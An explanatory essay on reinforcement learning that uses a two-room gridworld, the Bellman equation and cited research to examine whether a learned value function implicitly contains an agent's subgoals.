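# Whether a learned value function contains an agent's intermediate goals

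## What is a value function, and what is a subgoal?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a chess program or a robot that collects empty cans, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In many such problems the reward comes late. A chess program typically gets none until the game is over, but it still has to learn which early moves help it win. Agents usually do this with a value function, a learned estimate of how much future reward to expect from each situation the agent can be in.

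People who work towards something distant tend to describe what they do in terms of intermediate goals. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, gives the example of a man making breakfast. He walks to the cupboard, opens it and picks out a box of cereal, and each step has its own goal, such as grasping a spoon, which serves a further goal, such as eating. Must an artificial agent have intermediate goals like these to reach distant rewards? And if it has learned a value function, does it already have them? It may seem to, because states on the way to a reward become valuable themselves, which makes the function look like a map of subgoals covering every state. The answer depends a good deal on what "value" and "subgoal" mean, and both words have looser everyday senses that can cause confusion.

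### States, rewards and returns

In a simple example, an agent moves around a floor of 21 square cells, seven columns wide and three rows deep. Each cell is written as (column, row), with row 1 at the bottom. Columns 1 to 3 form the left room and columns 4 to 7 the right room. A thin wall runs between columns 3 and 4, with an opening only in row 1, so (3,1) is the doorway cell on the left side. The agent starts in the top left corner, at (1,3), and the goal is at (6,3), in the right room.

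The agent's *state* is the cell where it stands, and its *actions* are the four moves north, south, east and west. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it was. A *policy* gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. After every action, the environment returns a new state and a number called the *reward*. Here the reward is 1 when the agent enters the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step.

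Reward defines what the agent learns to obtain. Sutton and Barto credit Michael Littman with the "reward hypothesis", the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. They argue that a designer should reward a chess program for winning and never for taking pieces or controlling the centre, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them and still lose the game. They suggest other places to put knowledge about how to win, including the initial value function, which gives some support to the view that a value function contains subgoals.

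The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. In the two rooms it is 0.9, so a reward that arrives on the fourth step from now counts for 0.9³, or 0.729, of its face value. The choice of γ can affect which behaviour is best. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, an agent keeps returning to a state where it can take a reward of 1 now and 0 on the next step, or 0 now and 2 on the next step. Waiting is better when γ is 0.9 (1.8 against 1 for each round), the two choices are equal when γ is 0.5, and taking the immediate 1 is better when γ is 0.

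In the two rooms, discounting makes shorter routes worth more. Without it, a route of nine steps and a route of nine hundred would both return 1, and every cell from which the agent could eventually reach the goal would be equally good. Another of the textbook's exercises describes a robot that gets a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discount. The robot shows no improvement, because nothing in its reward favours escaping sooner.

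### Value and the Bellman equation

The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s onward when the agent follows a given policy. The related function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. V* and Q* are the same quantities under the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) notes that control theorists use "value function" only for the optimal one, while in reinforcement learning every policy has one.

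A state's value can be lower or higher than the immediate reward for leaving it. Sutton and Barto describe a five-by-five grid in which any move from cell A earns a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the bottom edge, any move from cell B earns 5 and takes it to a cell nearer the middle, and bumping into the outer edge earns -1. The discount is again 0.9. For an agent that moves at random, A has a value of only 8.8, because the agent lands where it is likely to bump into the edge, while B has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its reward. Under the best policy, A has a value of 24.4 and B 19.4, although the rewards are the same, because the agent behaves differently after receiving them. The textbook calls rewards primary and values secondary, since values are predictions of reward and would not exist without it, but the agent uses values to choose its actions.

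What ties the values of different states together is a simple fact about returns. The return from now is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step. Taking expectations on both sides gives the *Bellman equation* for a policy π:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ r + γV(s′) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′, and r is the expected reward on that step. In words, a state's value equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over whatever might happen. For the best policy the average over actions gives way to a maximum:

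V*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ r + γV*(s′) ]

Each state has one such equation, and in a finite problem with γ below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies them all. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey that shares its title with the textbook, explains the equation through dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining the solutions of its subproblems. Here the subproblems are finding the values of the next states. Every state poses a subproblem in this sense, including states that no sensible agent would visit, so a subproblem is not necessarily a subgoal.

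### The values of the two rooms

In the two rooms every move has a certain outcome and only one step pays, so the solution is easy to write down. A cell that is d steps from the goal by the shortest open route is worth 0.9 to the power d − 1. The start is nine steps away and the doorway cell five. These are the values under the best policy, to three decimal places:

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Between | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 | Col. 7 |
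|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | 0.430 (start) | 0.478 | 0.531 | wall | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0 (goal) | 1.000 |
| Row 2 | 0.478 | 0.531 | 0.590 | wall | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| Row 1 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.656 (doorway) | open | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 0.810 |

The goal's value is zero because value counts only future reward and the episode ends there. The reward of 1 is for the step that enters the goal. Cells (3,3) and (4,3) are adjacent, but a wall separates them, and their values are 0.531 and 0.900 because value depends on how far the agent has to walk. Cell (7,3), in the far corner beyond the goal, has the maximum value, 1.0.

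The agent uses this table to choose a move by looking one step ahead. For each move, it adds the reward to 0.9 times the value of the cell where it would land, then takes the move with the largest sum. At the doorway cell, it moves east, which gives 0.9 × 0.729, or 0.656. Bumping into the south wall gives 0.590 because it wastes a step, and moving north or west gives 0.531 because the agent would have to come back. The sum has to include the reward because the goal cell's value is zero, so an agent at (5,3) that compared only the values of neighbouring cells would stay away from the goal.

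As Sutton and Barto show, an agent that knows V* can behave optimally over the long run by looking one step ahead and picking the best-looking move each time, because the values already account for everything that comes later. To look ahead, it must know where each move leads. An agent that knows Q* can pick the action with the highest value without searching or knowing where each move leads, because Q* already stores the result of each one-step search. Such values are called *cached* because the agent stores them from past experience and uses them without recomputing the consequences they summarise.

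The values so far assume the best policy. Suppose the agent always moves east instead. From the start it walks to (3,3) and pushes against the wall forever. From the doorway it walks to (7,1) and pushes against the outer wall. Under this policy (5,3) is still worth 1 and (4,3) is still worth 0.9, but every other floor cell, including the doorway, is worth 0. The doorway's value therefore depends on what the agent does next, and it is 0.656 only if the agent follows the best policy from there.

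### Learning values from experience

An agent usually starts without a map and cannot solve the equations directly. *Temporal-difference learning* estimates V from the steps that the agent actually takes. After moving from s to s′ and receiving reward r, the agent changes its estimate by the rule V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)], where α is a small step size. The bracketed quantity is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. Sutton and Barto illustrate the rule with a drive home. On leaving the highway, the driver expects the trip to take 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later, behind a slow truck, the driver expects another 10, so the earlier estimate should have been nearer 20 and can be raised immediately. The true figure was 23, but a method that waits for it cannot learn until the trip is over. Sutton and Barto call this approach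 bootstrapping because it corrects one estimate using another. For a fixed policy and a table with one entry per state, the estimates provably converge to the true values if the step size shrinks in a suitable way.

### Explicit and implicit subgoals

An *explicit subgoal* is an intermediate state that an agent represents separately as a target and directs part of its behaviour towards. An *implicit subgoal* is an intermediate state that an agent's values steer it towards, without the agent separately representing that state as a target.

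Some agents have explicit subgoals. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) surveys agents that act through options, which are reusable stretches of behaviour with their own policies and stopping rules. Many options have an objective, commonly specified by an internal reward that is separate from the environment's reward. In the two rooms, a designer could give the agent an internal reward of 1 for entering the doorway at (3,1) and end the option there. The agent would then have a second set of values for getting to the doorway, in which the cell (6,3) would have no special place.

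Sutton and Barto's golf example illustrates the implicit kind. Each stroke gives a reward of −1, so a position's value is minus the number of strokes still to come, and the best play from the tee is two drives and a putt. The value function has no entry for "reach the green", although a golfer would say that is what the drives are for. It gives a value of −1 to the region from which one putt is enough, and the best choice of club on the tee follows from the values of the places where the ball might land.

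An agent that works only in this second way is *flat*, meaning it chooses one basic action at a time, with no layer that sets subgoals. Klissarov and colleagues note that basic actions alone can always represent the best policy, although learning that policy in a large, realistic environment is often intractable. So an agent doesn't logically need explicit subgoals to reach distant rewards, and any intermediate goals a flat agent has must be implicit.

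This distinction is easy to confuse with two others. Sutton and Barto write that all reinforcement learning agents have explicit goals, but they mean the overall goal that the reward defines, which even a flat agent has. The other distinction is between terminal and instrumental goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes terminal goals as ends in themselves and instrumental goals as means to an end. An explicit goal can be instrumental, since an agent could represent the doorway as a separate target and still use it only to reach the other room.

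Two fully trained agents start at (1,3). One is flat, and the other has the doorway as an explicit subgoal. Both take four moves to the doorway cell and five more to the goal, so someone who watched only those nine moves could not tell which agent was which.

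## How does the Bellman equation turn a distant goal into nearby ones?

The Bellman equation links each state's value to the value of the next state. It also holds over longer stretches of behaviour, and the argument for calling a value function a map of subgoals relies mostly on these longer versions.

### The principle of optimality

Richard Bellman set out the idea behind his equation in 1957 and called it the *principle of optimality*. Whatever an agent's first decision, the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from the state that decision leads to.

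In the two rooms, the last five steps of a best route must be a shortest route from the doorway to the goal. Otherwise, the agent could keep the first four steps, take a shorter route from the doorway and arrive sooner, so the original route would not be best. The same argument applies at any later point on the route. Reaching the goal from there is a smaller problem of the same kind, and V* already gives what an agent can earn by solving it.

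### From one step to any stopping point

The one-step equation has V* of the next state on its right-hand side. That state has a Bellman equation of its own, which one can substitute in, and so on. After n substitutions:

V*(s) = max over π of E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV*(sₙ) ]

Here sₙ is the state after n steps, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do during those steps. In the two rooms, the first eight steps of a best route give no reward, so the start's value of 0.430 equals 0.9 × 0.478, 0.9² × 0.531, and 0.9³ × 0.590.

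One doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance. A *stopping time* T is the moment picked out by a rule that looks only at what has happened so far. "Stop on first reaching the doorway" is such a rule, and *Safe Dynamic Programming* (2021) uses the first arrival in a set of states as its example of one. "Stop on the last visit to the doorway" is not, because an agent standing there cannot yet know whether it will come back. For any stopping time:

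V*(s) = max over π of E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T + γᵀV*(s_T) ]

The value of a state is the most the agent can expect from the rewards it collects before stopping plus the discounted value of the state where it stops. If it never stops, the second term is zero.

To prove that the maximum equals V*(s), we show that it is at least V*(s) and at most V*(s). First, suppose the agent follows a best policy, and split its return at T. The return after T, measured from T, has expected value V*(s_T), because the future depends only on the state at T and not on how the agent got there. A best policy therefore makes the bracketed quantity equal to V*(s), so the maximum is at least V*(s). Second, suppose the agent acts in any way until T and then switches to a best policy. Its expected return is exactly the bracketed quantity. This return cannot exceed V*(s), because the agent could actually behave this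 way, so the maximum is at most V*(s).

The first half uses the *strong Markov property*, under which the past is irrelevant at stopping times as well as at fixed times. Yu, Mahmood and Sutton (2017), in *On Generalized Bellman Equations and Temporal-Difference Learning*, use it to prove the identity for a fixed policy, where there is no maximum to take. They also allow stopping rules that involve chance, such as tossing a coin at each step and stopping at the first head. *Killed resolvents and measure-valued stopping gains for reflected optimal stopping* (2026) studies problems where the only decision is when to stop. It treats the version with a maximum as standard, and its proof likewise combines the strong Markov property with joining one stretch of behaviour to another.

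Yu and colleagues also prove a stronger result. If the rule gives the agent some chance of taking a step from every state before stopping, then the policy's true value function is the only function that satisfies the stopping-time equation. By contrast, a rule that always stops immediately reduces the equation to V(s) = V(s), which any function satisfies.

### A long problem and its short equivalent

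Let T be the moment when the agent first reaches the doorway cell. Every route from the left room to the goal goes through that cell, and nothing pays before it. The stopping-time identity then reduces the nine-step problem to a four-step one, in which the agent tries to reach (3,1) and receives a final payoff of 0.656 when it gets there. The best it can do is arrive in four steps:

0.9⁴ × 0.656 = 0.430

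This is the start's value in the full problem. A designer could remove the right-hand room, give the agent a reward of 0.656 at the doorway, and get the same values and best moves everywhere on the left. The final reward has to account for everything the agent would have done afterwards, as V* does.

The crossing point can be wider than one cell. Every route from the start also crosses column 2, and the agent can first enter it at the top after one step, in the middle after two, or at the bottom after three. The three cells are worth 0.478, 0.531 and 0.590. Discounted for the steps needed to reach it, each is worth 0.430 to an agent at the start, so all three are equally good places to cross and each lies on a best route. If one of the cells led to a longer route, its discounted value would be lower and it would be a worse place to cross.

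If the floor were slippery, the arrival time would be uncertain, and we would have to average the discounts rather than discount by the average time. An agent that reached the doorway in four steps half the time and in six steps the other half would keep an average of 0.594 of the doorway's value, slightly more than the 0.590 it would keep if it always took five.

This is the best support for the subgoal thesis. If every route from the agent to a distant reward crosses some line, the value of each state on that line is exactly what crossing there is worth. The agent can then treat those states as nearby targets with the right payoffs and ignore what lies beyond them. Because the line can be drawn anywhere between the agent and the reward, a complete value function supplies interim targets for the whole state space. An opponent could reply that a method that works for every state doesn't single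 any of them out as a subgoal.

Writers tend to state the thesis as a description of normal practice. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) remark that reinforcement learning models often treat highly rewarding states as end goals and high-value states as subgoals. They don't argue for this, and mention it on the way to proposing a different account of goals. The identity above is probably the best argument for treating high-value states as subgoals.

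### How the value travels back from the goal

The nearby targets appear one after another as an agent or its designer computes the values. Suppose every entry in the two-room table begins at zero, and a computer repeatedly applies the one-step Bellman equation to every cell at once. After the first sweep, only the three cells next to the goal have nonzero values. After the second, the cells two steps away do too. The doorway reaches its value of 0.656 on the fifth sweep, and the start stays at zero until the ninth.

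Values spread faster when the stopping time is longer. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, tested this on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with a discount of 0.9. Each move went in the intended direction two times in three and in one of the other three directions otherwise. With ordinary moves, the region of correct values grew by one cell per sweep. They then replaced the moves with ready-made behaviours, each of which took the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways. Each sweep now used the Bellman equation with T set to the moment of arrival in a hallway. When the goal was in a hallway, every cell in the adjoining rooms had an accurate value after one sweep, and every cell on the grid had one after two.

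When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway behaviours alone could not solve the task, because they only took the agent to hallways. The stopping-time identity for V* allows any behaviour before T, but the hallway behaviours were too narrow a set. After the researchers restored the ordinary moves alongside them, the values spread outwards one cell per sweep until they reached the first hallway, then room by room. By the fourth sweep, the values were close to correct everywhere.

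The hallways made the computation much faster but didn't change its result. Sutton and colleagues point out that V* is the same with or without the longer behaviours. Someone who thinks the value function already contains the subgoals can take this as support, since stopping at the hallway added nothing to the final table.

### Following rising values

Once the table is complete, an agent in the two rooms does not have to pick a line to cross. If a step's outcome is certain and the step gives no reward, the Bellman equation for a best move reduces to V*(s) = γV*(s′). With γ at 0.9, value therefore rises by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 11%, on each unrewarded step of a best route. From the start, the agent passes through cells with values of 0.430, 0.478, 0.531, 0.590, 0.656, 0.729, 0.810, 0.900 and 1.000, then enters the goal and receives its reward.

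A flat agent can therefore reach the goal by comparing neighbouring cells and always moving to one with a higher value, until it is next to the goal and the reward determines the last step. It passes through the doorway because the doorway has a higher value than its neighbours on the left and a lower value than (4,1) on the right. It never needs to represent the doorway, or even the goal, as a place to get to.

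It works because V* measures how far the agent has to walk to the goal. If the agent instead scored cells by their straight-line distance from the goal, it could move along the top row to (3,3), three cells from the goal, and stay there, because a wall blocks the way east and every other move takes it further away. To get out, it would have to be told about the doorway or search far enough ahead to find it. V* has no such traps, because from every cell the agent can reach, some move leads to a higher-valued cell or directly to the reward.

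The steady rise depends on the reward coming at the end. In Sutton and Barto's five-by-five grid, cell A has a value of 24.4 under the best policy, but the cell the agent moves to next has a value of only 16.0. An agent that only moved towards higher values would not make this move, even though the reward of 10 plus the discounted value of the next cell, 0.9 × 16.0, equals A's value of 24.4. When outcomes are uncertain, a step without a reward leads to a higher value only on average, so a good move can still land the agent in a state with a lower value.

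### Searching a few moves ahead

Game-playing programs have long used the n-step identity. A chess program cannot follow every line of play to checkmate, so it searches to a limited depth and scores the positions where it stops. It then works backwards, assuming the best move for itself at its own turns and the best reply at its opponent's. Sutton and Barto describe this kind of search as expanding the right-hand side of the Bellman equation several times and putting an approximation of V* at the ends of the branches. If the values at the ends were exact, a deeper search would choose no better moves than a one-step search and would take more computation.

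In the two rooms, the agent has four moves at each step, so a full search from the start to the goal covers 4⁹, or 262,144, sequences of moves. A three-move search covers only 64. If the agent gave the final cells no score, all 64 sequences would score zero, because none reaches the reward. If it scores the final cells with V*, the best sequences end at (3,2) or (2,1), each worth 0.590, and 0.9³ × 0.590 gives 0.430 again. These cells are the agent's interim targets for this search only. After it moves, it searches again and may find different ones.

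*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) analyses the same arrangement for agents that learn both a value function and a model of their environment. It starts by treating planning over a fixed number of steps as the special case in which every final state is assigned a value of zero. Adding a learned value lets the agent account for consequences beyond the end of its plan.

Large games have too many positions for a program to compute exact values. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Programs learn an approximation instead. Graves, Günther and Luo (2020), in *Affordance as general value function*, cite TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that rivalled human champions, as an early success of this approach. They compare learned values to what psychologists call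 affordances, the possibilities for action that an animal perceives in its surroundings, such as a person seeing that a staircase is climbable. In both cases, an agent responds now to something whose good or bad effects come later. The comparison is close to the subgoal thesis, but it concerns predictions about actions, and a person can see that a staircase is climbable without wanting to climb it.

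### What the argument needs

The Bellman equation is a theorem about the optimal value function, V*, and a learned value function only estimates V*. Reducing a distant goal to a nearby one also requires that states contain everything relevant about the past and that the reward hasn't changed since the agent learned its values.

The proof uses the first of these when it treats the future after T as depending only on the state at T. Suppose the goal gives a reward only if the agent has picked up a key at (1,1). The doorway is worth 0.656 to an agent that has the key and is five steps from the goal. An agent without the key needs nine steps to go back for it and then reach the goal, so the doorway is worth 0.430. A table with one entry per cell cannot hold both numbers. "Reach the doorway" is then no longer a safe interim target, because the shortened problem gives the agent the same final payoff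 whether or not it arrives with the key.

The remedy is to include in the state whether the agent has the key, which doubles the 21 cells to 42 states. With ten such items, there would be 21 × 2¹⁰, or 21,504, states. Amir and colleagues raise the same difficulty with a rat that must visit several places in order, within set intervals, to get food. They accept that an agent could in principle learn the task from ordinary states and a suitable reward, but the states would have to record every visit and interval, and the number of states would generally grow exponentially.

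Inaccurate values cause a different problem, because they can give the agent a nearby target that doesn't lead to the goal. Suppose the agent estimates the value of (3,3) as 0.95, perhaps because it doesn't know about the wall, while its other values are correct. An agent at (2,3) or (3,2) that looks one step ahead will enter that corner. There, a step south is worth 0.9 × 0.590 = 0.531, while pushing against the wall seems to be worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The agent will push against the wall forever unless it revises its estimate.

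Looking further ahead helps because discounting shrinks the final score. If the agent in the corner searches six moves ahead, waiting there seems worth only 0.9⁶ × 0.95, or 0.505, so it leaves for the doorway. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* generalizes this. Compared with a one-step search, a search of H steps reduces the effect of errors in the values by at least a factor of γᴴ⁻¹, but it adds the effect of errors in the agent's model of where its moves lead. Deeper search therefore helps when the values are less reliable than the model.

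In the worst case, a one-step search can lose a lot by relying on approximate values. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) considers agents that cannot fully observe their state and that look ahead using an upper or a lower bound on the true values. If the two bounds are never more than ε apart, the agent loses at most ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy. With γ at 0.9 that is 11ε, so a gap of 0.05 allows a loss of up to 0.55. An agent at the start of the two rooms can lose at most 0.430 anyway, so this guarantee rules nothing out. Real agents often do much better, partly because they don't need good values everywhere. Sutton and Barto note that TD-Gammon may well have made bad decisions in a large fraction of backgammon positions without this hurting its play, because those positions never came up against expert players.

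A change in the reward makes even perfect values out of date. Suppose the designer moves the goal from (6,3) to (7,1), in the bottom right corner. The doorway is now four steps from the goal and should have a value of 0.729, and every other value in the left room should rise by the same factor of 1/0.9. Their order is unchanged, so the old table still leads the agent correctly to the doorway. In the right room, it leads the agent up to the old goal, away from the new one. The doorway remains a good interim target, but the cached values don't show that the left half of the table is still reliable and the right half is obsolete. Amir and colleagues make the related complaint that agents whose states are tuned to one reward may struggle when the reward moves even slightly.

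### Goals as preferences over experience

Amir and colleagues then propose deriving states from goals. They define an experience as a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. All routes to the park are equivalent for someone who only wants to get there, but if she also wants coffee on the way, the routes past the café are no longer equivalent to the others. They call each class of equally good distributions a *telic state*, from the Greek *telos*, an end. Maximising expected reward is one of many possible goals in this scheme, which they say extends reinforcement learning without contradicting it.

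They also think that values cannot explain where goals come from. If an agent's goals determine its value function, using that function to choose the goals would be circular. This is not much of a problem for an agent whose reward is given from outside, as in the two rooms, because the agent doesn't have to choose its final goal. It matters more for people and animals, whose goals are the paper's main concern.

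Their example of an intermediate goal comes from chess. They argue that checkmate is too remote in the opening to suggest a concrete plan, because a player can usually look only a few moves ahead, and that a more local goal, such as developing the pieces and controlling the centre, is more useful. But this doesn't show that a player needs the local goal. A program with a good learned value function has the same short horizon, and it scores the positions at the end of its search by how likely they are to lead to a win. Either an explicit subgoal or an accurate value function can therefore guide a short search, though a human player without such a value function may well have to rely on the subgoal.

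The method they sketch produces intermediate goals because it caps how much an agent can change its policy in one update. If a desired telic state is too far from what the agent's current policy produces, the algorithm creates a new state between them. This new state blends current and desired experience at the edge of what one update can reach, and the algorithm ranks it between the two. An agent that could change its policy without limit would get no intermediate goals this way, whereas the Bellman equation divides a distant problem in the same way however capable the agent is.

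## Does a high value mark a state out as a subgoal?

If a value function shows which states are subgoals, the obvious way to find them is to look for the states with the highest values. *Explicit-Implicit Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Tasks with Sparse Reward* (2023) describes a working method that does this. Its agent generates several candidate subgoals from its current state and final goal, ranks them with a learned value function, and pursues the one with the highest value. The two-room example is small enough to check whether ranking by value would pick out the doorway.

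### The highest values lie past the doorway

The doorway cell has a value of 0.656, and every cell in the right room except the goal has a higher one. Three of them, (5,3), (6,2) and (7,3), have the maximum value of 1.0. An agent at the start that took the highest-valued cell as its subgoal might choose (7,3), in the far corner beyond the goal, although no best route goes there. The doorway, which every route goes through, ranks twelfth. Any threshold low enough to include the doorway also includes (7,3). A high value is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a state to be a useful subgoal.

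This happens because V* measures only what lies ahead of a cell and ignores how many steps it takes to get there. A defender of the subgoal thesis could correct for this by discounting each cell's value for every step the agent needs to reach it. The doorway then scores 0.430, the same as the start's value. The corner cell (7,3) is ten steps away by a route that avoids the goal, so it scores 0.9¹⁰ × 1.0, or 0.349. That is lower than the doorway's score, as it should be. But all 16 cells that lie between the start and the goal on at least one best route tie at 0.430. The corrected score rules out the three cells in column 7 but does not distinguish the doorway from the other cells on the best routes.

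It also requires the distance from the agent to each candidate, which V* does not contain. Jurgenson, Avner and colleagues (2020), in *Sub-Goal Trees*, use a value function that gives the cost of the lowest-cost path between any two states. Their agent picks the intermediate state that minimises the total cost of reaching it and then the goal, and splits each half of the journey in the same way. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals* (2021) defines a subgoal as the midpoint of the path between the current state and the goal. From the start of the two rooms, the midpoint falls between the doorway cell and (4,1). From (3,2), though, the goal is six steps away and the midpoint is (4,2) or (5,1), both ordinary cells in the right room. These methods use values to find subgoals, but they choose states that divide the journey well, whether or not those states have high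 values.

Ranking by value can still work if something else limits the candidates. If the agent at the start considered only cells within four steps, the doorway would have the highest value. With a limit of three steps, the highest-valued cell would be (3,2) or (2,1), and with a limit of six it would be (4,2) or (5,1). The limit determines which cell becomes the subgoal, and the values only ensure that it lies in a good direction.

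### A steady climb with no resting point

Along a best route, the value rises by 11% at every step, including those into and out of the doorway, from 0.430 at the start to 1.000 beside the goal. An agent starting nine steps from the goal in an open corridor would pass through the same values, so this sequence alone does not show that the route went through a doorway. The full table does contain a clue, because the value jumps between neighboring cells on opposite sides of the wall, but the agent cannot move directly between those cells.

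The doorway isn't a local peak in V* either. Value keeps rising until the agent receives the reward, so a peak can occur here only where the agent is about to receive one, as in the three cells next to the goal, and not at a stage along the way.

Robot designers want values without peaks before the goal. *Optimal Navigation Functions for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2014) describes navigation functions, smooth functions whose slope leads a robot to its goal from any starting position. According to *Boundary-Aware Value Function Generation for Safe Stochastic Motion Planning* (2024), an optimal value function has no local maximum inside the region where the robot can safely move if the reward there is zero except around the goal. But *PEARL* (2018) analyses a value function with two local maxima, one by the goal and one on the far side of some obstacles. An agent that follows rising values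 from the far side gets stuck at the second maximum unless the obstacles move. A peak before the goal would therefore make a poor subgoal, because the agent would have no reason to leave it. An agent with an explicit subgoal needs a rule for switching to its next target when it arrives.

Even if the doorway doesn't stand out in the values, it might stand out in the network that computes them. Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, trained neural-network agents to go from one room to another through a door. After the agents had explored, an algorithm compared successful routes with unsuccessful ones and identified the door as a subgoal. Some agents then received an extra reward there. They learned faster than control agents with the same total reward, and more of their artificial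 neurons responded to the area around the door. The control agents showed no such concentration, but some eventually learned the task equally well, so a network can solve the task without it. The extra reward also raises the values around the door, which may explain the concentration better than having a subgoal as such.

### Blocking the doorway

The doorway differs from most other cells because the agent cannot reach the goal without it. If the designer blocks (3,1), the start's value falls from 0.430 to 0. If the designer blocks (4,3), which has a value of 0.900, the start's value stays at 0.430 because other routes are just as short. Of the 19 cells other than the start and the goal, only (3,1) and (4,1), the two sides of the opening, change the start's value when blocked.

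Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) use a version of this test in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*. They define a bottleneck state as one that lies on every path from the start to the goal. To test a state, they attach a large penalty to it, keep a small reward at the goal, and solve the problem again. If the start's value is above zero, the agent can reach the goal without visiting that state. With a penalty of 10 at the doorway, the agent does best by staying in the left room, so the start's value is 0 and the doorway counts as a bottleneck. When moves have uncertain outcomes, Tulli and colleagues first turn each possible outcome into a separate action that always has that outcome. This leaves the bottlenecks unchanged, because the same paths reach the goal.

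The size of the fall in the start's value also matters. Suppose a second opening joined (3,3) to (4,3). The start would then be five steps from the goal and worth 0.656. Blocking (3,3) would send the agent back to its old route and reduce the start's value to 0.430, while blocking (3,1) would change nothing. The effect of blocking a state also depends on where the agent starts. For an agent that starts at (4,2) in the original layout, blocking the doorway leaves the value at 0.810. In all these cases, the doorway's own value before it is blocked is 0.656. Whether a state is a useful subgoal depends on how it relates to a particular start and goal, and we cannot determine this from its value.

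A state can pass the test without being a goal. Tulli and colleagues consider people who give instructions but leave out steps that seem inevitable to them. For example, a tourist asks a robot for a route to an art museum and expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, but the robot plans a trip by metro. The river and the city centre are only candidate goals. The tourist may have been looking forward to the river or may not care about it, so the robot asks about both places.

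The removal test requires more than V*, because the table gives the start's value only with the doorway open. To find the value with the doorway closed, one must either know where each move leads and solve the problem again, or block the doorway and let the agent learn new values.

Two floors with the same values can differ in whether the agent needs the doorway. Suppose the designer opens the wall between (3,2) and (4,2) but subtracts 0.139 from the agent's reward for going through from left to right. An agent at (3,2) that goes through can expect 0.9 × 0.810 − 0.139, or 0.590, the same as it gets by going round through the old doorway. Every cell therefore keeps its old value. If the designer now blocks the old doorway, the start is still worth 0.430, because the agent can use the new opening. Replacing the penalty with a door that opens on about 30% of attempts would have the same effect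 without changing the reward. So V* alone is not enough to determine whether the doorway is indispensable.

### Several conditions, one number

A value function loses more of a task's structure when the task has several conditions, because it reduces the task to one number. Suppose again that the goal gives a reward only if the agent has picked up a key at (1,1). Klissarov and colleagues count both keys and doorways as bottlenecks, because both give the agent access to new states. A person would probably list two subgoals, fetching the key and going through the doorway.

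The start's value is 0.430 whether or not the task needs a key, because the agent can reach the goal in nine steps either way. With the key, it takes two steps to reach the key, two more to reach the doorway and another five to reach the goal. The removal test distinguishes the two cases, because blocking (1,1) reduces the start's value to 0 when the agent needs the key and leaves it at 0.430 when it doesn't.

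In the key task, the value is 0.430 at the start, with or without the key, and at the doorway without the key. But an agent at the start can go east or south if it has the key, and should go south if it doesn't, while an agent at the doorway without the key should go west. The value measures how much reward the agent can still expect, but not which conditions it has yet to meet.

That information is in the states, which record whether the agent has the key. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Aronowitz argues that how an agent divides up possibilities can reveal what it values. She imagines three agents in the same hedge mazes. One trims the hedges and needs to represent their height, another finds its way through and needs little more than a floor plan, and a third clears obstacles and needs to know how heavy they are. Someone who saw only how each agent represented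 the maze could guess its job. Similarly, states that record a key are better evidence that the key matters than any single value in the agent's table. Aronowitz accepts that in artificial agents like these the states may merely reflect the reward. Her claim that the states form part of what an agent values is about people and agents like them, whose ways of dividing up the world also come from habit, culture and values they no longer hold.

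In *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues tested whether people track progress towards a subgoal separately from progress towards the final goal. Participants steered a truck to a package and then to a house, and the package sometimes jumped to a new place. Some jumps changed the distance to the package but not the total distance. The equivalent in the two rooms would be to move the key from (1,1) to (3,2), which puts it three steps from the start instead of two but leaves the start's value at 0.430. Such a jump doesn't change the value for an agent that has only a value function for the whole task, but an agent with separate values for reaching the package should register a setback when the package jumps further away.

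The participants' brains did respond to the jumps. In nine people, jumps that took the package further away produced an electrical response similar to the one that follows a disappointing reward. In a brain-scanning study of 30 other people, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which earlier studies had linked to such disappointments, increased with the predicted size of the setback. In a smaller study of 14, jumps that brought the package closer activated the right nucleus accumbens but not the left. The nucleus accumbens often responds to better-than-expected rewards.

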